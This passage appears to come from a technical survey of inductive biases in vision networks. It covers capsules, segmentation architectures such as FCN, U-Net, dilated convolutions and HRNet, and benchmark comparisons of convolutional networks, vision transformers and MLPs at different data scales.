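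Hinton's alternative was the capsule, a group of units whose output is a vector. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) developed the idea into a working network. The vector's length represents the probability that a part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and angle. Each capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the vector of every larger object it might belong to. The network then repeatedly strengthens the connections whose predictions agree. For example, a nose and a mouth predict the same face only if they are in the right arrangement.

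Capsules did well where arrangement matters most. On images of two overlapping handwritten digits, their error was 5.2 percent, against 8.1 percent for a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6 percent, worse than Springenberg and colleagues' single network without pooling three years earlier. Capsules have not replaced ordinary convolutional networks. One reason, suggested by Fan and colleagues' results, may be that on common classification benchmarks a network gains little from keeping track of arrangement in its later layers.

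Go programs need exact positions, because moving one stone by one point can decide whether a whole group lives or dies, and a program has to choose among 361 points. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose candidate moves with a 13-layer convolutional network that had no pooling and a stride of 1 throughout, so every layer kept the full 19×19 board. Small filters still suit the game because stones interact mainly with their neighbours, and weight sharing suits it because the same local patterns occur all over the board. Without downsampling, however, the receptive field grew slowly. One layer of 5×5 filters and eleven of 3×3 reach 13 points in each direction, so the receptive field of a unit at one edge did not extend to the opposite edge. The last layer also added a separate learned constant for each point, which could make moves more likely in some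 parts of the board than in others.

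## Labelling every pixel with convolutional networks

AlphaGo's network could keep the board at full size because it has only 361 points. A photograph from Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset widely used to test segmentation, has 2,097,152 pixels. One 64-channel layer at that resolution would have to store 134 million numbers. Segmentation networks therefore usually shrink their maps, as classifiers do, and then have to recover the lost detail. Researchers developed the main methods for this between 2014 and 2020.

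### Context against position

A small grey patch could belong to a road, a wall or a car, so labelling its pixels requires context from a wide area. Pooling supplies that context with little computation but discards exact position. An object 20 pixels wide spans 2.5 cells of the final feature map at an output stride of 8, but less than two-thirds of a cell at a stride of 32, where it shares that cell with its surroundings.

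*U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) describes how this conflict limited an earlier method, which classified each pixel from a patch of the image around it. Large patches required more max pooling, which made the boundaries less accurate, and small patches contained little context. The method was also slow, because the network ran once per pixel on patches that mostly overlapped.

### Fully convolutional networks

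Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, removed the repeated work by converting a classifier into a network that labels all parts of an image in one pass. A fully connected layer does the same calculation as a convolution whose filter covers its entire input map, so they rewrote the classifier's fully connected layers as convolutions. The converted network accepts an image of any size and produces a grid of class scores. The converted version of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, produces a 10×10 grid from a 500×500 image in 22 milliseconds, while classifying 100 separate crops would take 120 milliseconds.

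The converted classifier still has an output stride of 32. Long and colleagues enlarged its scores to the size of the image by interpolation, but the result was too coarse, so they added finer maps from earlier layers:

1. A 1×1 filter turns the map at stride 16 into class scores. There are 21 scores per position, for 20 kinds of object and the background.
2. The network doubles the size of the scores from stride 32 and adds them to the scores from stride 16.
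3. The same two steps bring in the map at stride 8, and the network enlarges the sum to full size.

The table shows mIoU on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2011, with VGG16 as the classifier. The last column comes from *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016), an extended version of the paper with better training settings.

| Finest map used | 2014 | 2016 |
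|---|---|---|
| Stride 32 | 59.4 | 63.6 |
| Stride 16 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Stride 8 | 62.7 | 65.5 |

The finer maps added 3.3 points in 2014 and 1.9 in 2016. Better training settings added 4.2 points to the stride-32 network without changing its architecture. The finer maps also work poorly alone. Networks cut off at the stride-16 and stride-8 layers scored only 22.4 and 9.2, because those layers have small receptive fields and too little processing before them to recognise objects.

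Long and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a coarse map must lose by shrinking the correct labels by various factors, enlarging them again and scoring the result. This gave an approximate upper limit on mIoU of 86.1 at stride 32 and 96.4 at stride 8. A network that recognised everything correctly at stride 32 would lose about 14 points, whereas theirs lost about 40. They conclude that recognition, not resolution, limits this score, but warn that mIoU is a poor measure of fine detail.

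Shelhamer and colleagues measured the value of context by blacking out parts of the images. When they hid everything except the objects, in both training and testing, the score for the object classes fell from 84.8 to 76.1. When they hid the objects instead, the network still scored 37.8, compared with 29.1 for a network that received only the objects' outlines. Most of the information is in the objects, but the surroundings add some.

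### U-Net

A U-Net has a contracting half and an expanding half. The contracting half is an ordinary convolutional network with four max pooling steps, each of which halves the feature map's width and height and doubles the number of channels. Each step of the expanding half doubles the map's width and height, halves the number of channels, and appends a copy of the feature map of matching size from the contracting half. Two 3×3 convolutions then combine the enlarged map with the copy.

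A U-Net passes on far more information than Long and colleagues' network, which reduces each finer map to 21 scores per position before adding it. The U-Net copies between 64 and 512 channels from each finer map and has several layers that learn how to use them.

Ronneberger and colleagues designed the U-Net for microscope images, for which few labelled examples exist. One of their training sets had 30 images. In a 2015 contest, the U-Net reached an intersection over union of 92 percent on one set of cell images, where the runner-up reached 83 percent, and 77.5 percent on another, where the runner-up reached 46 percent.

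These margins do not show how much the copied maps contributed, because the training method was also unusual. Ronneberger and colleagues stretched and bent the training images at random, which is a realistic way for tissue to vary. They also gave extra weight to errors in the narrow gaps between touching cells. If d₁ and d₂ are a background pixel's distances to the two nearest cells, the extra weight is

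10 · exp(−(d₁ + d₂)² / 50)

The extra loss weight is about 7.3 in a gap between cells four pixels wide, and nearly zero in one 20 pixels wide. Training therefore put more emphasis on exact position where a coarse segmentation would have merged two cells.

### Dilated convolution

Instead of recovering lost positions, a network can avoid discarding them. Removing a stride keeps the map fine but halves the reach of every later filter. Dilated convolution restores the reach by spacing out the pixels that a filter samples. In one dimension, with filter K, input X and dilation r,

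H(i) = Σ K(a) · X(i + r·a), summed over a

A dilated convolution with dilation r = 1 is an ordinary convolution. A filter k pixels wide spans k + (k − 1)(r − 1) pixels, so a three-pixel filter with a dilation of 8 spans 17 pixels but still has three weights.

*Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions* (Yu and Koltun, 2015) doubles the dilation from layer to layer. Stacking four 3×3 layers with dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 widens the receptive field to 3, 7, 15 and then 31 pixels. Four ordinary 3×3 layers have the same number of weights but reach only 9 pixels.

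They applied the idea to VGG16 by removing its last two pooling layers. The layers after the first removed pooling layer got a dilation of 2, and the layers after both got a dilation of 4, so the network could still start from its ImageNet weights. It scored 67.6 on PASCAL VOC 2012, compared with 62.2 for the 2014 version of Long and colleagues' network at stride 8. The retrained 2016 version of that network scored 67.2 on the same test, so most of the apparent gain may have come from training rather than from the finer map.

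Yu and Koltun also tested wider context separately. They added a module of dilated layers, with a receptive field 67 cells wide, to the end of a network that produces 64×64 maps. The map stayed the same size, and the score rose from 69.8 to 72.1. The module helped only after they changed its starting weights so that each layer at first passed its input through unchanged.

### Grid artefacts

Dilated filters skip pixels, which can leave a visible grid in the output. With a dilation of 2, the output at position 10 depends on inputs 8, 10 and 12, and the output at position 11 depends on 9, 11 and 13. Neighbouring outputs have no inputs in common, as *Smoothed Dilated Convolutions for Improved Dense Prediction* (2018) points out. In two dimensions, the layer acts as four separate layers on four interleaved grids, so adjacent pixels can get inconsistent labels. *Understanding Convolution for Semantic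 Segmentation* (2017) calls this problem gridding.

Dilated layers skip pixels if their dilations share a common factor, however many are stacked. Three layers with a dilation of 2 have a receptive field 13 pixels wide, but each output depends on only seven of the 13 pixels in a row, or 49 of the 169 in the square. Dilations of 1, 2 and 3 give the same width and use every pixel. Yu and Koltun's sequence also uses every pixel because it starts with a dilation of 1. *Fast and Accurate Entity Recognition with Iterated Dilated Convolutions* (2017) makes the same point about this design applied to text.

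Gridding can persist in a network whose early layers are ordinary convolutions. In *Dilated Residual Networks*, Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser (2017) attribute it to a form of aliasing that occurs when feature maps contain finer detail than the dilated filter can sample. A single active pixel passed through a 3×3 filter with a dilation of 2 produces nine separate dots instead of a solid block.

"Dilated Residual Networks" replaces the last two strides of a ResNet with dilation, which gives an output stride of 8 with the same number of weights. Dilation leaves a grid pattern in the output, and the paper makes three changes to remove it. It replaces an early max pooling layer, which produced sharp isolated responses, with convolutions. It adds layers with dilations of 2 and 1 at the end to smooth the output. It also removes the shortcut connections around these added layers, because they carried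 the grid pattern past the smoothing. On Cityscapes, a 26-layer network with these changes scored 68.0 mean IoU, compared with 67.3 for a 50-layer dilated network without them and 66.6 for an ordinary 101-layer ResNet.

The finer map also helped classification, where position should matter less. Dilation lowered ImageNet error from 30.4 to 28.0 percent for the 18-layer ResNet and from 24.0 to 22.9 percent for the 50-layer one. Yu and colleagues suggest that subsampling can erase small or thin objects such as tripods, which later layers cannot recover.

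### What a coarse map costs

The cleanest test of output stride changes the stride but keeps the weights and the reach of the filters the same. *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2017) did this with a 50-layer ResNet extended by three blocks, using dilation ("atrous" convolution) to make up for each stride removed. The table compares the paper's mIoU with Long and colleagues' ceilings, but only approximately, because the ceilings come from an earlier edition of the PASCAL VOC dataset.

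| Output stride | Cells across a 20-pixel object | Ceiling from resolution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 | 96.4 | 75.2 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 92.8 | 73.9 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| 128 | 0.16 | 50.9 | 42.3 |
| 256 | 0.08 | not calculated | 20.3 |

Reducing the stride from 32 to 8 raises the score by about 5 points. At stride 8, the network is still about 25 points short of a perfect score, and the ceiling accounts for fewer than 4 of those points. Lost position information therefore causes a small part of the error at the strides that segmentation networks use. At strides of 64 or more, it is the main cause of error, and the score falls almost as fast as the ceiling.

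Wider dilation cannot fully replace pooling as a source of context. On a 65×65 map, a 3×3 filter with a dilation of 32 fits all nine sampling points inside the map only at the centre. When the dilation is close to the width of the map, only the filter's middle weight falls on the map at most positions, so the filter acts almost like a 1×1 filter. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged the features over the whole image and added the result to every position. This global pooling runs alongside the fine map instead of replacing it.

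Keeping a fine map takes a lot of computation. In a 101-layer ResNet, an output stride of 16 requires dilation in nine layers, but an output stride of 8 requires it in 78, all of which then run on larger maps. In *Encoder-Decoder with Atrous Separable Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared keeping a finer map with adding a small decoder in the style of U-Net. The decoder enlarges the final map by a factor of four, appends 48 channels from an early layer with a stride of 4, applies two 3×3 convolutions and enlarges the result again. The table gives the mIoU on PASCAL VOC 2012 and the billions of multiply-add operations.

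| Output stride | Without decoder | With decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75.4 (52) | 77.4 (74) |
| 16 | 77.2 (81) | 78.9 (101) |
| 8 | 78.5 (276) | 79.4 (298) |

At stride 16, adding the decoder gains 1.6 points for 20 billion extra operations, while moving to stride 8 without a decoder gains 1.3 points for 195 billion extra. The decoder's benefit shrinks from 1.9 points at stride 32 to 0.8 at stride 8, which is consistent with it mainly restoring positions lost in the coarser map.

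### Keeping every position

Even dilated networks usually keep an output stride of 8. *Split-Merge Pooling* (Hosseini Jafari and Rother, 2020) removes subsampling altogether. It splits the feature map into four smaller maps, one for each position in a 2×2 window, where an ordinary network would keep only one value per window. The network processes the four maps separately with the same weights. At the end it puts the outputs back in their original positions, so every pixel gets its own prediction.

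Applying an ordinary filter to every second pixel is the same as applying a filter with a dilation of 2 to the full map. Long and colleagues had noted this equivalence for an older trick that runs a network on shifted copies of an image. Split-Merge Pooling therefore computes a fully dilated network in pieces that fit into memory. It also keeps the weakness of dilation, since neighbouring pixels go to different pieces at the first split and share no later computation.

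The table compares three versions of a 101-layer ResNet on all classes and on poles, which are only a few pixels wide. GTA-5 consists of street scenes rendered by a video game.

| | Cityscapes, mean | Cityscapes, poles | GTA-5, mean | GTA-5, poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output stride 32 | 65.5 | 39.2 | 74.6 | 47.3 |
| Finer maps added, to stride 8 | 69.1 | 56.1 | 76.7 | 57.1 |
| Split-Merge Pooling | 69.2 | 63.3 | 80.3 | 76.8 |

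On Cityscapes, keeping every position barely improved the mean over adding finer maps, which takes much less computation, but it gained 7 points on poles. On GTA-5 it gained 3.6 points on the mean and almost 20 on poles. Hosseini Jafari and Rother point to the labels as a reason for the difference. People drew the Cityscapes outlines and sometimes made small errors, such as labelling a tree trunk visible through a bicycle as bicycle, whereas the game's labels are exact. Scores on hand-labelled data therefore understate the harm from losing position, because a prediction more accurate than the label counts as an error. On GTA-5, keeping every position helped more than adding layers, since an 18-layer network with Split-Merge Pooling scored 77.5, higher than the 101-layer network at stride 32.

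Splitting requires extra computation when the network labels new images. Five splits produce 4⁵ = 1,024 pieces, and the last layers have to process each of them, one after another or on several processors. Training keeps only one randomly chosen piece at every split, so it takes no more memory or time than ordinary pooling.

### A high-resolution stream throughout

*Deep High-Resolution Representation Learning for Visual Recognition* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents HRNet, which processes fine and coarse feature maps in parallel. Two strided convolutions first reduce the image to a quarter of its width and height. One stream then stays at that resolution to the end, while the network adds streams at strides of 8, 16 and 32. Each stream repeatedly receives the sum of all the streams' maps, with finer maps shrunk by strided convolutions and coarser ones enlarged by interpolation.

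The fine stream takes relatively little computation because it has few channels. It has 48 in the larger version, and each coarser stream has twice as many as the last. Doubling the channels quadruples the weights of a 3×3 layer, but halving the resolution leaves a quarter of the positions, so a 3×3 layer takes 1,296 multiplications per image pixel in every stream. A dilated ResNet-101 applies 3×3 filters to 512 channels at stride 8, which takes 36,864 multiplications per image pixel.

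| Network | mIoU on Cityscapes | Billions of operations per image | Millions of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated ResNet-101 | 75.7 | 1,662 | 52.1 |
| DeepLabv3 (Chen and colleagues, 2017) | 78.5 | 1,779 | 58.0 |
| DeepLabv3+ (the 2018 version with a decoder) | 79.6 | 1,445 | 43.5 |
| HRNet, 40 channels | 80.2 | 493 | 45.2 |
| HRNet, 48 channels | 81.1 | 696 | 65.9 |

The larger HRNet labelled an image in 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.41 for DeepLabv3, but used more memory, at 1.79 gigabytes against 1.15.

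Wang and colleagues also tested versions of the network with parts removed. Merging the streams only once, at the end, gave a score of 74.8 on Cityscapes, compared with 76.4 with repeated exchange. These networks started from random weights, so they score lower than those in the table. A network with only the fine stream, and about as many parameters and operations, did much worse, which suggests that position is not enough without context. Context without position failed as badly at locating people's joints. Predictions from the coarsest stream scored below 10 points of average precision, while standard HRNets scored 74 to 75 on images of the same size.

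### Weakening the prior or working around it

Fully convolutional networks, U-Net and the DeepLabv3+ decoder keep the assumption behind pooling. Their main path still pools, but a second path carries fine maps around the pooling to the last layers, which learn how much to use them. Dilation and Split-Merge Pooling weaken the assumption by removing the steps that discard position. HRNet combines the two approaches. Its coarse streams still shrink their maps, but its fine stream keeps its resolution after the first two layers.

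All of these methods keep weight sharing, and dilation replaces one fixed assumption with another. The weights between a dilated filter's sampling points are zero whatever the data, just like the weights outside an ordinary filter's window, and grid artefacts appear when the skipped pixels matter. The decoders avoided these artefacts and needed far less computation, which probably explains why working around pooling with a decoder became at least as common as removing it.

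Transformer-based networks have since beaten the scores above on the standard benchmarks, although U-Nets remain common in medical imaging. Older methods still appear in other fields too. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, describes DeepLabv3 as an encoder, with dilation in the last one or two blocks to give an output stride of 16 or 8.

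## Convolutional networks and transformers with little and much data

The transformers that overtook convolutional networks in segmentation build in fewer assumptions about images. The usual explanation for their success is that built-in assumptions help when data is scarce but limit accuracy when it is plentiful. If that is right, a convolutional network should be more accurate than a transformer of similar size when training images are few. With enough images, the transformer should overtake it, and the convolutional network's accuracy should level off, just as the error of the shared estimate stopped falling in the earlier crossover example. The first prediction has held up fairly well, although the gap is now small. The evidence for the second is much weaker than it seemed in 2020.

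### The 2020 experiment

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained vision transformers on three collections of labelled photographs: ImageNet (1.3 million images), its superset ImageNet-21k (14 million), and JFT-300M, a private Google collection (303 million). They then fine-tuned each network by training it further on ImageNet. The table shows the resulting ImageNet accuracy for networks with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

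| Pretraining images | ViT-Base/16 | ViT-Large/16 | ViT-Huge/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | not tested |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

After pretraining on 1.3 million images, the transformers were a few percentage points behind ResNets of comparable size. The ResNets followed the design that Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Big Transfer (BiT)*. The largest BiT ResNet had reached 87.5 percent on ImageNet. After pretraining on 303 million images and fine-tuning on larger images than those used for the table, ViT-Large reached 87.8 percent and ViT-Huge 88.6 percent. ViT-Large took about a fifteenth as long to pretrain as the largest BiT ResNet on the same kind of chip.

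Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained networks on random subsets of JFT-300M to find the crossover. ViT-Base/32, which runs slightly faster than a 50-layer ResNet, did much worse than that ResNet on 9 million images and better on 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks behaved the same way, so the crossover for these designs lies between 9 and 90 million images. The ResNets also levelled off sooner, consistent with the second prediction.

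The table of accuracies also shows that the larger transformer gained more from extra data. Going from 14 to 303 million images raised the accuracy of ViT-Base/16 by only 0.2 points but that of ViT-Large/16 by 2 points. A comparison can therefore favour either architecture depending on the model sizes chosen, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also compared networks by the total computation used in pretraining on JFT-300M. The multiplier after each ResNet's name gives its number of channels as a multiple of the usual number.

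| ResNet | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Accuracy | Transformer | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 77.5% | ViT-Base/32 | 55 | 80.7% |
| ResNet-50, ×2 | 199 | 82.1% | ViT-Base/16 | 224 | 84.2% |
| ResNet-152, ×2 | 1,126 | 85.6% | ViT-Large/16 | 783 | 86.3% |
| ResNet-200, ×3 | 3,306 | 87.2% | ViT-Large/16, trained longer | 1,567 | 87.1% |

Averaged over five datasets, the transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as the ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Hybrids, in which a ResNet processes the image before the transformer does, did best when computation was limited. One reached 84.9 percent with 106 exaFLOPs, while ViT-Base/16 reached 84.2 percent with 224. At the largest size compared, a hybrid and a plain transformer both reached 87.1 percent, so starting with convolutions no longer helped.

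In these experiments, "scarce data" means little data in total, including pretraining data. A transformer can do well on a task with few training images if it has already learned about images from a larger collection. On Oxford Flowers, which has 2,040 training images, ViT-Large/16 scored 89.7 percent after pretraining on ImageNet and 99.6 percent after pretraining on JFT-300M.

### Training a transformer on ImageNet alone

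Within two months, a different training recipe had removed most of the gap at 1.3 million images. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, kept the ViT-Base/16 architecture and trained it only on ImageNet, for the same 300 passes through the data. After fine-tuning on 384×384 images, their model, DeiT, reached 83.1 percent accuracy, compared with 77.9 percent for Dosovitskiy and colleagues' network at the same resolution. Training took about two days on one machine with eight graphics cards.

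The new recipe relied mainly on data augmentation, which trains the network on altered versions of the images. RandAugment applies random distortions such as small shifts, rotations and colour changes. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle. Repeated augmentation puts several copies of the same image, each altered differently, into one batch. The recipe also used stochastic depth, a form of regularisation that randomly skips layers during training to limit overfitting. Touvron and colleagues removed or replaced these ingredients and measured accuracy on 224×224 images.

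| Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.8% |
| RandAugment removed | 79.6% |
| Mixup and CutMix removed | 75.8% |
| Repeated augmentation removed | 76.5% |
| Optimiser changed from AdamW to stochastic gradient descent | 74.5% |

The network hardly learned without random erasing or without stochastic depth, though Touvron and colleagues note that the remaining settings may no longer have suited it. Each of the other single changes in the table lowers accuracy by 2 to 7 points, about as much as the original gap between the architectures. Comparing the two architectures under different training recipes therefore reveals little about their inductive biases.

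Augmenting the training set with shifted copies of its images can also replace part of what weight sharing builds in. In the crossover example, the copies act as additional measurements for the less constrained network, so the crossover moves to a smaller dataset. *A Survey on Cell Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification* (2024) reports Steiner and colleagues' (2022) finding that carefully tuned augmentation and regularisation generally let transformers reach the same accuracy with a tenth of the training data.

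Convolution kept a small advantage. Touvron and colleagues used a procedure similar to DeiT's to train RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network with 84 million parameters. It reached 82.9 percent on ImageNet, compared with 81.8 percent at the same resolution for DeiT, which has 86 million parameters. When both were trained from scratch on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, RegNetY-16GF scored 98.0 percent and DeiT 97.5 percent. The first prediction still holds, but the margin is about one point instead of several.

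Touvron and colleagues then removed that margin by using convolutional networks as teachers. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's answers as well as the correct labels. A DeiT student reached 81.9 percent accuracy with another DeiT as teacher, and 82.7 percent with a convolutional teacher, even though the DeiT teacher was 81.8 percent accurate and the convolutional one only 80.0 percent. The best combination at this resolution and training length reached 83.4 percent, higher than the strongest teacher's 82.9. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits the convolutional network's inductive bias. The better evidence for this is that the less accurate convolutional teacher produced the more accurate student. They also found that distillation cut the share of images that the student and the convolutional network classified differently from 13.3 to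 10.2 percent, but this is weak support because a student that copies any teacher will tend to agree with it more.

### Redesigning the convolutional network

The ResNets in the 2020 comparison were a 2015 design, while the transformers benefited from years of refinement in language processing. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu, Mao and colleagues updated a ResNet-50 one step at a time, using design choices from transformers but no attention. They compared it with Swin, a transformer that reintroduces some of the assumptions of a convolutional network by limiting attention to local windows and shrinking its feature map in stages. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet without extra training data.

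| Change, added to the ones above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 76.1% |
| Modern training recipe | 78.8% |
| Layers redistributed, image cut into 4×4 patches at the start | 79.5% |
| Depthwise filters and more channels | 80.5% |
| Wider interior in each block, 7×7 filters | 80.6% |
| Fewer nonlinear steps, fewer and different normalisation layers | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the map | 82.0% |
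| Swin transformer of similar cost, for comparison | 81.3% |

The training recipe accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained. The rest came from many small changes, few of which involved locality, weight sharing or pooling. Widening the filters from 3×3 to 7×7 relaxed locality, but it only recovered the 0.7 points lost by reordering the layers. Filters wider than 7×7 brought no further gain. So most of the ResNet's deficit came from old training methods and design details that had little to do with its assumptions about images.

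The resulting network, ConvNeXt, also performed about as well as transformers when Liu and colleagues pretrained it on about 14 million images. On 384×384 images, the large version reached 87.5 percent accuracy, compared with 87.3 percent for a Swin transformer of the same size. A plain ViT-Large/16 reached 86.8 percent with nearly twice as much computation per image, although other researchers had trained it with their own recipe.

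ConvNeXt differs from Swin in several ways, so Liu and colleagues also built versions of it that, like a ViT, keep a 14×14 feature map from the first layer to the last. These versions differ from the ViT mainly in using convolution instead of attention. Trained on ImageNet alone, they were about as accurate as transformers of the same size.

| Size | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt of the same shape |
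|---|---|---|
| Small, 22 million parameters | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Base, 87 million | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Large, about 305 million | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Accuracy here depended on the shape of the network and hardly at all on the choice between convolution and attention. The standard ConvNeXt-Base, which starts with a fine feature map and shrinks it in stages, scored 83.8 percent, while the constant-resolution version scored 82.0 percent with slightly more computation. For image classification with 1.3 million training examples, gradual downsampling seems to be a more useful assumption than locality in every layer. The two versions' training settings were not identical, but the standard version also scored higher at the small and large sizes.

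### Equal computation on billions of images

The second prediction concerns datasets of hundreds of millions of images or more, so ImageNet and ImageNet-21k are too small to test it. Even at that scale, the 2020 result depended on which convolutional network was used for comparison. According to *CoAtNet* (2021), the best previous result from JFT-300M came from NFNet-F4+, a purely convolutional network that reached 89.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 88.6 percent for ViT-Huge.

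Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, extended this comparison to JFT-4B, a collection of about four billion labelled images. They trained NFNets of increasing depth and width, leaving the design otherwise unchanged. They compared their best result with published results for transformers pretrained on about three billion images, and estimated how long each model would have taken to pretrain on the same type of Google chip.

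| Network | Pretraining time (core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 280,000 | 90.45% |

With repeated augmentation during fine-tuning, the NFNet reached 90.4 percent, compared with 86.8 percent for the best NFNet without extra data, so a convolutional network also gains a great deal from pretraining. As Smith and colleagues increased the computation from 400 to 110,000 core hours, the loss on held-out JFT images fell along a straight line on a log-log plot. If the built-in assumptions had become a limit within this range, the line would have flattened.

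The comparison has weaknesses. Smith and colleagues estimated their training times by eye from typical speeds, and the NFNets suit this chip better than other chips. The transformers' scores come from papers that used different fine-tuning methods. All the scores are within 0.3 points of one another and close to the level where errors in the ImageNet labels make further gains hard to interpret. The result is therefore stronger evidence that convolutional networks don't fall behind transformers than that the two are exactly equal. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that pretrained transformers outperform pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison, and that computation and data matter more than the choice between sensible designs.

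Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that ResNets needed two to four times as much computation as transformers. The two results agree if the extra computation was due to the particular ResNets and not to convolution. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that the main restriction on a deep convolutional classifier is shift invariance, which is close to true for naming the object in a photograph. In terms of the crossover example, V may be so small for this task that the error it causes is not noticeable even with billions of images.

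The largest CoAtNet, which combines convolution with attention, did slightly better than any network in the table, reaching 90.88 percent after pretraining on three billion images. Its advantage may come from that combination or from other aspects of the design.

### Networks with almost no assumptions about images

In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tested whether a large dataset can replace every built-in assumption about images. They used fully connected networks, which receive the pixels as an unordered list. They trained these networks on images reduced to 64×64 pixels, either from scratch on each dataset or after pretraining on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k, and augmented the images with random flips, crops and Mixup. They compared the results with those of a small ResNet, which received the images at their original size.

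| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, from scratch | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Same, with augmentation | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| Fully connected, pretrained without augmentation | 69.9% | 43.0% | 47.1% | 15.2% |
| Same, pretrained with augmentation | 91.5% | 76.4% | 62.7% | 38.7% |
| Twice as deep, averaged over 100 crops of each test image | 95.5% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 51.5% |
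| ResNet-18, from scratch, with augmentation | 93.2% | 75.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

After pretraining on 12 million images, the fully connected network overtook an un-pretrained ResNet-18 on the three datasets of small images. But augmentation contributed as much as scale. On CIFAR-10, a network pretrained on 12 million images without augmentation was less accurate than one trained from scratch on 50,000 images with augmentation. Bachmann and colleagues describe augmentation as an indirect inductive bias and found that it leads the network to learn more localised features.

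On ImageNet, the fully connected network remained 18 points behind a ResNet trained on a tenth as many images. This seems to be partly because it had not fully learned translation invariance. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised its ImageNet accuracy from 43.3 to 51.5 percent, but averaging added little more than a point on CIFAR-10, where objects are usually centred. The network's lower input resolution probably also reduced its ImageNet accuracy. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for missing inductive bias, but their results so far support this only for small images.

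They also calculated how best to divide additional computation between a bigger network and more images. The best number of parameters grew roughly as C^0.35 and the best number of images as C^0.65, where C is the computation. With ten times the computation, the best choice is therefore about 4.5 times as many images and 2.2 times as many parameters. For transformers, the usual finding is that both should grow as C^0.5, or by a factor of about 3.2. The fully connected network needs a larger share of its computation for data because it has more to learn about images from examples.

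In *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases*, Cazenavette and Lucey (2021) compared small networks trained on little data. They trained networks of one to twelve blocks, with 128 channels, to predict hidden pixels in unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's features to measure how useful those features were. Convolutional networks did best at both pixel prediction and classification, followed by MLP-Mixers, which use fully connected layers to exchange information between positions. Transformers were far behind.

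The transformers failed to learn even very basic properties of images. In some of the experiments, each brightness value entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn that a brightness of 100 is closer to 101 than to 200. The convolutional networks largely learned this, but the transformers' internal codes for the values looked almost random except between immediate neighbours. Because the datasets and the transformers were both small, Cazenavette and Lucey could not tell which caused the failure, and think it was probably both. DeiT's good result on CIFAR-10 came from a network with 86 million parameters, so size is likely to matter.

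### Local attention learned from data

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how local a head is by the average distance between an image patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. After pretraining on JFT-300M, some heads in the lowest layers attended to most of the image, while others consistently attended to nearby patches. This local attention was less pronounced in the hybrids, where a ResNet had already processed the image, which suggests that the local heads do the same work as early convolutional layers.

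The transformers also learned the layout of the image. Nearby patches had similar position embeddings, and the embeddings showed a row and column structure. Giving the network two-dimensional coordinates from the start did not improve accuracy. With only a few labelled ImageNet examples per class, a ViT-Base/16 pretrained on JFT scored 64.2 percent with ordinary learned embeddings, 64.0 percent with two-dimensional ones, and 61.4 percent with none.

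Learning to attend locally requires a lot of data. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) repeated the distance measurement on large transformers trained only on ImageNet, and found that the lower layers did not learn to attend locally. These networks were also much less accurate than those pretrained on JFT-300M. They infer that using local information early is important for good performance. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, because the smaller dataset could have harmed the networks in other ways.

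Raghu and colleagues found further evidence of the link with convolution when they compared the outputs of groups of first-layer heads, from the most local to the most global, with those of a ResNet's early layers. The more local the heads, the more their outputs resembled the ResNet's. But the transformers' first layers already combined local and global information, and the region of the image that affects a unit became global about halfway through the network. In ResNets, this region grew gradually and stayed highly local.

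When a transformer was trained on 3 percent of JFT-300M, or about 9 million images, its lower layers were already very similar to those of one trained on the full dataset. The higher layers needed far more data, especially in the larger network. The patterns that a small filter assumes are thus among the first things a transformer learns, which could explain why the advantage of convolution shrinks well before the dataset reaches hundreds of millions of images.

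### Newer comparisons and current image encoders

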